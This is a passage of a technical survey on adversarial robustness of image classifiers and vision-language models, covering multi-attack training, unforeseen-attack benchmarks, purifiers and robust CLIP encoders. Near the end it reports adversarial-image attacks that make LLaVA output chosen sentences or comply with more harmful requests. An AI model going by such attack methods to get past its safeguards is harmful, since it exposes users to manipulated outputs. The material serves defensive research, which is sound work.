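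$$-\|g\|\,s\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda s^2,$$

so the average risk should not rise as long as $s<2\|g\|\cos\psi/\lambda$. Suppose $\|g\|=1$, $\cos\psi=0.5$ and $\lambda=10$, which gives a safe limit of 0.1. A step of 0.05 lowers the average risk by at least 0.0125, whereas a step of 0.2 could raise it by 0.1. The more the two gradients disagree, the smaller the safe step. At 90 degrees or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

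The practical solution is to switch between attack types often during training. Wang and colleagues choose one type per training step, so the computation needed to generate attacks at each step does not grow with the number of types. They favour types that have recently improved overall robustness but still try the others occasionally. This helps only with attack types that the developer includes in training.

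### Is the conflict inherent?

The theorems support the view that the conflict is inherent, as do the gaps that keep appearing with very different methods. Analysis by synthesis, which doesn't use adversarial training, showed a trade-off between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ as clearly as adversarially trained networks did. If different attacks leave different features usable, a network of limited size has to divide its capacity between them.

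But much of the measured gap came from training. MSD raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.6% to 47.0% without changing the data, budgets or architecture, so a fundamental limit can't explain at least those 6.4 points. Tramèr and Boneh's own results also point to training. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a simple program could send images with black corners to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist. This would give the best average accuracy that the two specialists allow, but "avg" training didn't produce this solution.

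Their CIFAR-10 networks trained on two types of change also reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so they could fit both objectives, but this accuracy did not carry over to new images. This suggests a shortage of data or useful features. It doesn't rule out an inherent conflict, because a large enough network can memorise the training answers even if resisting both types on new images is impossible.

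*Generalist++* reports that an MSD network scored 46.08% under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack, slightly more than the 44.37% of a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ alone. If the conflict between perturbation types were strong, the network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ should have scored higher. The result is only suggestive, because a better-trained $\ell_\infty$ network might have beaten the MSD network, but it shows that the choice of training method can matter more than the conflict.

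Nobody has calculated the best possible union accuracy for photographs, so the size of any inherent conflict is unknown. Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test gives a rough idea of how much accuracy such a conflict could account for. The $\ell_\infty$ specialist misclassified 49.3% of images under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and MSD misclassified 53.0% under all three types. Removing the conflict completely would therefore raise union accuracy by less than four percentage points in that test, unless the new method also resisted $\ell_\infty$ attacks better than the specialist.

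## Attacks the defender did not train for

Even a perfect defence against three norms at once would protect only against changes that the developer had thought to include. An attacker who can't fool the network with pixel noise may bend the picture slightly or shift its colours. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. The network was 49.0% accurate against such changes but only 4.8% accurate against StAdv, which moves each pixel a short distance.

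### Knowledge sets

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe the problem as a game between a developer and an attacker.

1. The rules fix a set $K$ of attacks that may occur once the model is in use, and a knowledge set $K_{\text{learner}}$ of attacks that the developer knows about.
2. The developer trains a model using only information about the attacks in $K_{\text{learner}}$.
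3. The developer wins if the model's error on $K$ is at most $\gamma$ times the lowest error that any available model could reach.

The third rule accounts for attacks so strong that no model resists them well. If the lowest possible error is 40% and $\gamma$ is 1.25, the developer wins with an error of 50% or less.

The relation between the two sets gives three settings.

- With full knowledge, the sets are the same. A developer who trains against three norms and faces only those norms, at the same budgets, is in this position.
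- With partial knowledge, the developer knows some of the attacks. The attacker might use any change that leaves a person's answer the same, while the developer knows only the norm-bounded ones.
- With no knowledge, the sets don't overlap. The developer might prepare for changes too faint to see, and the attacker might then paste a visible patch onto the image.

Unforeseen attacks are usually a case of partial knowledge, in which the defender knows some attacks but not others. Dai and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting for image classification, because attackers can still use old attacks after new ones appear. The defender's knowledge is also incomplete if an attack has a larger perturbation budget than the defender trained against, such as 12/255 against a model trained at 8/255.

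### Scoring a defence against many attacks

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across attacks, since 30% may be excellent against one and poor against another. The competitiveness ratio divides the model's accuracy under an attack $P$ by the best accuracy that any model reaches under it:

$$\text{ratio}(P)=100\times\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

Suppose a defence scores 40% against an attack where the best model scores 50%, and 6% against another where the best model scores 60%. Its ratios are 80% and 10%, so its average is 45% and its worst case is 10%.

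Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy against each attack, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three ResNet-18 networks directly against that attack and averaging their accuracies. A larger network can exceed this estimate and therefore score above 100.

They also measure how suddenly a defence fails outside its training attacks. The stability constant compares a known attack $P_1$ with any other attack $P_2$ of nearly equal difficulty, where difficulty $s$ is the error of the ResNet-18 networks trained on that attack:

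$$\max_{P_1,\,P_2}\frac{|\text{acc}(P_1)-\text{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|},\qquad |s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le 3\%.$$

If two attacks have difficulties of 50% and 51% and the model's accuracies against them are 50% and 20%, the constant is 30. A low constant means that the model does about equally well against attacks of similar difficulty. The measure is fragile because it divides by the difference in difficulty, which can be tiny. Most of the published values are in the hundreds or thousands. Since accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, a value of 2,000 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by at most 0.05 points.

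### Good averages and very poor worst cases

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The types were attacks bounded by each of the three norms, colour shifts (ReColor), two kinds of warping (StAdv and the smoother elastic attack), two attacks on the compressed JPEG form of an image, and a perceptual attack that limits how different the image looks. Like RobustBench, they excluded models that run an optimisation loop at inference. The table gives the top three models in each ranking as of 2023.

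| Ranking | Training | Accuracy without attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Three norms, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | $\ell_2$ only, with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | Three norms | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | Perceptual training with variation regularisation | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | Perceptual training | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Manifold regularisation, with random perturbations only | 72.14% | 2.47 |

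The averages are respectable, and Dai and colleagues see them as progress. But a worst-case ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3% under some attack, since the best possible accuracy is at most 100%. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. A program that gives every image the same label would also score 10% under any attack, so it would rank first on the worst-case measure.

That comparison reflects the measure as much as the defences. The worst-case score is the lowest of 180 ratios, so one severe attack can determine it, and the strongest attacks go well beyond the usual budgets, up to 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, or about 25/255.

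Elastic and StAdv, which move pixels instead of recolouring them, were generally the hardest attacks to resist. The best model against elastic had an average ratio of only 38.48, and the best against StAdv had one of only 50.35. Neither model was among the top three overall.

Some ways of improving robustness to a single attack did not help against attacks left out of training. Dai and colleagues applied perceptual training to further networks and found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had better ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio, but the worst case stayed about the same and resistance to StAdv and ReColor fell. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because of elastic attacks. Including elastic attacks in training made little difference to this trend, so knowing about an attack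 may not be enough to defend against it.

### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-UA, which keeps a fixed group of attacks out of training. The paper gives the example of advertisers who alter their advertisements' pixels to get past ad blockers trained on older advertisements. The six attacks are $\ell_1$ noise, elastic warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image with striped textures. The attacker optimises the weather effects too. Optimised snowflakes were fainter than random ones but caused more errors.

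The score for each attack is the model's total accuracy at six strengths divided by the total for networks trained on that attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. Because accuracies are summed before dividing, strengths that are easy to defend against count for more than they would in the average competitiveness ratio. If the trained networks score 80% and 20% at two strengths and the model scores 72% and 2%, the score is 74, while averaging the two ratios gives 50.

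Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on ImageNet-100. The table gives some of their results, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Score against the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
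| $\ell_\infty$, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Best $\ell_2$ setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Every adversarially trained network did much better than the ordinary one, so adversarial training carries over to some extent. But raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 4 to 16 levels improved the $\ell_\infty$ score by 17 points and lowered the score against held-out attacks by almost five. A developer who chose the model with the best $\ell_\infty$ score would have picked one that did worse against the held-out attacks.

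The range of attack strengths tested also matters. A network trained on $\ell_2$ noise seemed to resist mild elastic warping, but its accuracy collapsed under stronger warping.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A defender can prepare for unknown attacks by training on a set of perturbations broad enough to contain most of them. Laidlaw and colleagues reason that many attackers want changes that people won't notice, so the ideal set would contain every such change. Because no formula for human perception exists, they use a neural network to approximate it.

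Their distance, LPIPS, comes from earlier work on image similarity. A network processes both images, and the distance depends on how far its internal activations differ. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations from all layers, after scaling so that no layer dominates just because of its size, then

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Shifting a picture by one pixel may change many colour values greatly but leave most of these activations similar, so the $\ell_2$ distance between the two pictures is large while the perceptual distance is small. Laidlaw and colleagues found that equally noticeable attacks of different types had similar LPIPS distances but very different $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances. An $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget would therefore have to be huge to cover them all.

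The method is ordinary adversarial training with the norm bound replaced by $d(\tilde x,x)\le\epsilon$. A neural network computes the distance $d$, which makes it hard to project an image onto the set that satisfies this bound. The training attack therefore subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever the image exceeds the limit. The network can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier itself as it trains. The trained classifier needs no extra computation at inference.

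Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement by collecting about 14,000 answers from online workers. Each worker saw an original image and an attacked one for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. The average AlexNet distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. This is good evidence for using the distance to rank types of attack, but weaker evidence for using it on individual images, where an attacker could look for cases in which the network and people disagree.

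The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The union covers $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, StAdv and ReColor, and the last column gives accuracy against LPA, the strongest of the paper's perceptual attacks.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
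| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training matched or exceeded the union accuracy of "max" training on all four attacks, and took about a quarter of the training time. On ImageNet-100, its best union accuracy against five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on $\ell_2$ noise alone. The AlexNet version's better CIFAR-10 result came with accuracy on unaltered images about 15 points lower than that of $\ell_\infty$ training.

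It is debatable whether these attacks were unforeseen. In one of the ImageNet-100 tests, almost every image vulnerable to $\ell_2$ or StAdv attacks was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The developer never ran StAdv during training, but the network may have seen many similar changes. The method is meant to work this way, but it assumes that future attacks will be hard to notice and that LPIPS will give them a small distance. A patch stuck on a road sign is easy to see, so it falls outside the set of changes the method covers, even if everyone can still read the sign.

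### Variation regularisation

Another approach leaves the perturbation set alone and makes the network less sensitive within it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the developer's perturbation set the source, $S$, and the attacker's the target, $T$. They assume that $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. If $h$ is the part of the network that computes features, its variation over a set $N$ is

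$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big],$$

the average over images of the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same image. Their main theorem bounds the extra loss from the larger set:

$$L_T-L_S\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The bound holds because the worst image in $S$ and the worst in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition. Together with this maximum, $\sigma$ and $\rho$ limit the difference in loss.

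The developer can't measure variation over an unknown target, so the argument has to bound it using variation over the source. Dai and colleagues do this with an expansion function $s$, where $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every network under consideration and $s(v)$ shrinks to zero as $v$ does. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the size of the perturbation set doubles the variation, so $s(v)=2v$ works when the source is $\ell_\infty$ noise of 8/255 and the target is 16/255. Any reduction in variation over the source then lowers the bound on variation over the target by twice as much. No such function exists if the source allows no perturbations, because variation over the source is then zero however large the variation over the target is.

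The training method adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss, equal to $\lambda$ times the variation over the source. The developer estimates this variation by running PGD on two copies of the image at once, pushing the network's outputs for them as far apart as possible. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the StAdv column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both StAdv and the training attack. The last column adds ReColor and larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ noise to these attacks.

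| Data and training attack | $\lambda$ | No attack | Training attack | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 1 | 85.21 | 67.38 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.91 | 48.84 | 18.62 | 12.59 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 80.56 | 49.63 | 34.27 | 25.68 |
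| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.1 | 78.01 | 50.80 | 42.37 | 31.82 |

The penalty raised accuracy against new attacks in every row without weakening the network against the attack used in training. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by ten points in one case, and required more computation during training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against all attacks is still only slightly above the 10% that a constant answer would score.

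Combining the penalty with perceptual training worked better. With a perceptual budget of 0.5, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. At the larger budget of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used, union accuracy rose by one percentage point, but accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8%.

The bound depends on the expansion function. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear one exists for linear feature extractors and norm-bounded noise, under a mild condition on the weights. For neural networks they had only measurements, from 315 saved networks per source attack. A straight line bounded the target variation in all four cases they plotted, which involved only $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. The gains against StAdv suggest that the link extends beyond such noise, but a future attack could still change features that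 barely move under the source attack. Dai and colleagues also say that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

### Updating the model after each new attack

A developer who can't predict the next attack can plan to repair the model quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) call this goal continual adaptive robustness in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. In this setting, the knowledge set grows as the defender discovers new attacks. The definition limits the model's loss under the worst known attack for each image, with a looser limit during a grace period after each discovery and a stricter one at all other times.

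Retraining on every known attack would meet the stricter limit best, but it takes a long time. Fine-tuning the existing model for a few more rounds is quicker but tends to undo earlier protection. When Dai and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks and fine-tuned it only on StAdv, its accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

Their remedy is to penalise the distance between the network's outputs for a clean image and for its perturbed version. This resembles variation regularisation, which compares two perturbed versions. They prove that the difference in loss between any two attacks depends on how far each can move the outputs, plus a term for sampling error. Unlike the 2022 theorem, this one doesn't require one perturbation set to contain the other. With the penalty in both stages, the same update lowered $\ell_2$ accuracy only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

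In the main experiment, the developer knows about $\ell_2$ attacks at first and then discovers StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ and ReColor in turn. Each update makes ten passes (epochs) through the training data. Every batch of images uses one known attack, and attacks that currently cause a higher loss are used more often. The table compares the final networks on all four attacks. For the two methods that use updates, the hours include the initial training and all three updates.

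| Method | Union accuracy | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch on all four, "max" | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Updates with "max", no penalty | 36.02% | 26.75 |
| Updates with one attack per batch and the penalty | 34.92% | 26.86 |

Updating with "max" and no penalty took the same total time as the regularised method and ended about one point higher. The regularised method took longer to train initially (17.2 hours instead of 8.7), but its last update was faster (3.4 hours instead of 8.5) because "max" has to run every known attack on every image. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

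Before any update, the initial penalty also raised the union accuracy of the network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks from 1.24% to 31.27% across all four attack types. The first update, fine-tuning on StAdv, then made the regularised network worse against attacks that the developer had yet to discover, a loss that a developer who tests only on known attacks would miss. Its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell from 34.0% to 15.4%, and its union accuracy fell to 15.29%.

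Dai and colleagues also tested initial training against 12 attack types, including eight from a later version of ImageNet-UA. For a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, penalising changes caused by random noise gave the best union accuracy, 8.36%, compared with 1.31% without a penalty. No single attack reduced that network below 26%, so union accuracy was low because different attacks broke different images. Tramèr and Boneh's networks, by contrast, usually resisted both types of attack on an image or neither. In later updates, the random-noise penalty often lowered union accuracy.

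Continual updating assumes little about what future attacks will look like, but it does assume that the defender will discover them and can reproduce them for training. The grace period begins when the defender discovers an attack, not when someone first uses it, so undiscovered attacks don't count towards the loss in the definition. An attacker who keeps a method secret faces only the protection the current model already has.

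## Moving a defence from one model to another

Dai and colleagues needed up to 61 hours to train one network against four attack types, so a defence that also worked on other models could save a lot of computation. A developer might place a purifier trained for one classifier in front of another, put a robust component into a larger system, or repeat a training recipe on a new architecture or dataset. Good results on the first model don't guarantee that any of these will work.

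### One purifier for several classifiers

A purifier $g$ takes in an image and returns an image, so it fits in front of any classifier that accepts the same format. If its output $g(x+\delta)$ is close enough to the original image $x$, a classifier that labels $x$ correctly should also label the output correctly, without retraining.

How close a purified image must be to the clean one depends on the classifier. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) compared two purifying networks trained to minimise the pixel difference from the clean image. Under attacks of 4/255, the network with the smaller pixel error gave 20.0% accuracy and the other gave 51.4%. The small perturbation that remained after purification grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their final purifier,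 HGD, to make the classifier's internal outputs match those for the clean image. They report that HGD also protects classifiers other than the one used in training.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, treat purification as translating attacked images into clean ones. Their purifier is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. They add residual blocks, which compute a correction to their input instead of replacing it. During training, a second network scores how much each patch of the output looks like part of a real clean image. The training loss also penalises differences from the original clean image in pixel values and VGG19 features.

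The purifier processes a CIFAR-10 image in 3.5 milliseconds. An earlier reconstruction method took about 28 milliseconds, and Defense-GAN, which rebuilds the image with a generative network, took 3,750. To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained the purifier on attacks against InceptionV3 and placed it in front of two other ImageNet classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
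|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 alone | 66.9 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50V2 with purifier | 63.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 40.1 |
| InceptionResNetV2 alone | 80.8 | 21.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| InceptionResNetV2 with purifier | 78.2 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 74.1 |

The purifier almost restored InceptionResNetV2's normal accuracy, but ResNet50V2's accuracy remained well below normal. This may be because InceptionResNetV2 is more similar to InceptionV3 than ResNet50V2 is.

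### An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier

Zhang and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, but they attacked the classifiers without the purifier. The attacker had the classifier's parameters but didn't know that a purifier would process the image first. Their additional robustness check varied the number of attack steps and the perturbation size, but it didn't include an attack on the purifier and classifier together.

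Researchers call such an attacker oblivious. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain that Carlini and a co-author defined this threat model to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker. Resisting an oblivious attacker is therefore weak evidence of security. Even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its parameters. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious.

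An attacker who knows about a differentiable purifier can include it in the gradient by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

The last factor is the gradient of the classifier $f$ at the purified image $u$. The matrix $J_g(x)$ describes how each purified pixel changes with each input pixel, so multiplying by its transpose turns that gradient into one for the original image. In practice, the attacker runs PGD on the purifier and classifier as if they were one network.

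Athalye and Carlini did this to HGD, with no other change to PGD, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with perturbations of up to 4/255. In every case, they could also make the model give any wrong label they chose. Pixel Deflection, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise. Athalye and Carlini attacked it using BPDA and again reduced accuracy to 0%.

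The 2025 purifier would not necessarily fall to 0% too, but it is a neural network like HGD, so the same attack should be easy to try. The accuracies in the table are only upper bounds on its white-box robustness. Two other results give reason for caution. A version trained only on PGD examples had 71.1% accuracy under PGD but 27.8% under AutoAttack, which suggests it had learned to remove patterns typical of one search method. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after an FGSM attack and purification was 94.6%, higher than the classifier's 89.6% on clean images.

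Label leaking, an effect that Liao and colleagues describe, may have caused the second result. FGSM often uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A purifier trained on many such images might learn to use this information, which would help only against attacks that reveal the label in the same way. Purification may also have made the images easier to classify for some other reason.

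Each new pairing of purifier and classifier needs to be tested with its own attack, even if the purifier has been tested thoroughly with another classifier. Suppose a purifier shrinks every perturbation to a quarter of its size, so an attack of 8/255 leaves 2/255. This protects a classifier that fails only at 3/255, but not one that fails at 1/255. Real purifiers also change the direction of the perturbation, and an attacker can look for directions that the purifier handles badly and the new classifier is sensitive to.

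### Robust encoders inside larger systems

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and descriptions similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the inputs. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can do this for classes it was never specifically trained to recognise, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

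Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them, use CLIP's image encoder and pass its output to a language model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, note that a weakness in a shared encoder spreads to every system built on it. A robust encoder could likewise protect them all, provided they can still use its embeddings.

TeCoA, an earlier method, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples so that attacked ImageNet photographs still match the text for the correct class. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this method. It trains only on the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also compares only the directions of embeddings, so their lengths can change, and vision-language models use both direction and length.

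Their alternative, FARE, doesn't use labels or text. It minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. For each training image, PGD searches for the perturbed version $z$ whose new embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. The clean image is itself one of the permitted versions, so a low loss also keeps its embedding close to the original.

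Suppose the rest of a system changes its output by at most $K$ times the change in the embedding. Then, under any permitted attack, its output differs from the original system's output on the clean image by at most $K\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$. This explains how one encoder can protect several systems without retraining them. However, $K$ may be large for a language model and PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so protection isn't guaranteed.

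Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put it into two vision-language models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, without changing anything else. The table shows results for LLaVA, with TeCoA and FARE both trained at 4/255. Caption quality is a CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100. The question columns give percentage accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images.

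| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

On clean images, FARE kept more of the original quality than TeCoA, and the two were about equally robust on question answering. The protection also carried over to OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model. OpenFlamingo's caption score under the same attack rose from 1.1 to 22.8.

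In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. The test used six sentences, with 25 images for each. With 10,000 attack steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack worked on every image with the original encoder and on none with FARE.

### What a robust encoder leaves open

FARE's protection weakens beyond the perturbation size used in training. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE at a higher image resolution and attacked LLaVA at 8/255. The average caption score fell from 87.6 without an attack to 39.0 under an improved version of PGD, and to 13.0 under a stronger attack that used several reference captions and repeated the search on images the attack had not yet broken. Attacks that try to make the model output a chosen sentence also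 largely succeeded again.

A robust image encoder doesn't protect the text input either. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a robust text encoder. With a vision-language model, an attacker can just type a harmful request. Schlarmann and colleagues tested 40 such requests on LLaVA. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 requests using the original encoder and 13 using the robust FARE encoder. When the image was adversarially perturbed by up to 16/255, it complied with 24 and 15 respectively, and at 64/255 with 36 and 23. FARE therefore prevented most of the extra compliance caused by the smaller image attack, but it didn't reduce compliance when the attack was in the text alone. They call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

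Malik and colleagues argue that keeping embeddings close to CLIP's limits how robust an encoder can become. They instead used an encoder adversarially pre-trained on a very large set of images and text, and trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with it. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, this system had an average caption score of 41.6 and answered 25.9% of questions correctly, compared with 13.0 and 14.2% for FARE. It also did better on clean images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP, because the new encoder had far more adversarial training than FARE. It does show how much robustness and clean performance a developer may give up by choosing an encoder that needs no changes to the rest of the system.

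### Repeating a training recipe

Adversarial training that works with one image encoder can fail with another. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder, its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its performance under the stronger attack was zero. With the robust encoder, the same kind of training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%.

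These gains came from updating only the connecting layer and language model. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, apparently because it damaged the robust features from pre-training.

Robustness on ImageNet also poorly predicted which encoder would work best in LLaVA. ViT-B/16, an image network adversarially trained only on ImageNet, had a caption score of 7.3 under the stronger attack, lower than FARE's. Malik and colleagues had seen signs of this in a test that needed less compute. They fitted a linear map from each robust network's features to CLIP's embeddings, then attacked the result on several zero-shot classification tasks. The networks trained only on ImageNet did poorly. ViT-B/16 is also smaller than the FARE encoder, so its training data may not be the only reason for its low caption score.

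Rankings can change with the dataset and the training budget. The table gives Schlarmann and colleagues' percentage accuracies for CLIP classifiers under two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. The "other datasets" columns are averages over 13 datasets that weren't used for fine-tuning.

| Recipe and training budget | ImageNet, 2/255 | Other datasets, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
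|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 62.3 | 43.6 | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 60.6 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

TeCoA clearly outperforms FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it uses in training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes FARE as the better method outside ImageNet and combines the two in one encoder. In the table, however, FARE leads on the other datasets only when both methods train at 4/255, and its lead under the larger attack is half a point.

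A recipe's settings matter too. TeCoA originally used two PGD steps and ten passes through the data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that ten PGD steps, two passes and a different optimiser work better, so a comparison using the original settings would underrate the method. It also reports that another method's published setup did worse when moved to ImageNet.

*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied TeCoA and FARE to three other vision-language models, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. For matching images with text, it trained ALBEF for four passes and the other two for one. For locating a described object in an image, it stopped after one pass because both methods reduced performance significantly. These studies usually change the architecture, data and task together, so the effect of each can't be separated,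 but they show that a developer should expect to tune and test a recipe again on each new model.

### Combining two robust models

Tramèr and Boneh point out that running a model that resists noise together with one that resists rotations may produce a system that resists neither noise nor rotations.

Suppose the two models average their scores for a picture of a cat. Under a noise attack, the noise specialist gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, but the rotation specialist, which has no protection against noise, gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9. The average is 0.35 for "cat" and 0.65 for "dog", so the answer is wrong. A rotation can produce the same scores with the two models' roles reversed. Choosing the more confident model doesn't help, because in both cases the attack has fooled that model.

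The developer could accept an answer only when both models agree. The attacker would then have to fool both models to cause a wrong answer, but could still block a correct one by fooling just one. In Tramèr and Boneh's toy task, no combination of an $\ell_\infty$ specialist and an $\ell_1$ specialist can work well against both attacks, because their theorem also covers combined classifiers.

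## Defences that do extra work on each input

Running two specialist models on every image roughly doubles the computation for each prediction. Many test-time defences use far more, up to several hundred times what the classifier alone needs. Their developers reported gains in robustness that seemed to justify the extra computation, but most of these shrank or disappeared when other researchers attacked the complete defence.

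### Purification and model adaptation

A static classifier computes $f_\theta(x)$ with the same parameters $\theta$ for every image. The two kinds of test-time defence that Croce and colleagues distinguish change different parts of this expression:

$$\text{purification: } f_\theta(P(x)),\qquad\text{model adaptation: } f_{\theta(x)}(x).$$

Here $P$ is the procedure that cleans the image, and $\theta(x)$ stands for parameters or activations adjusted for that image.

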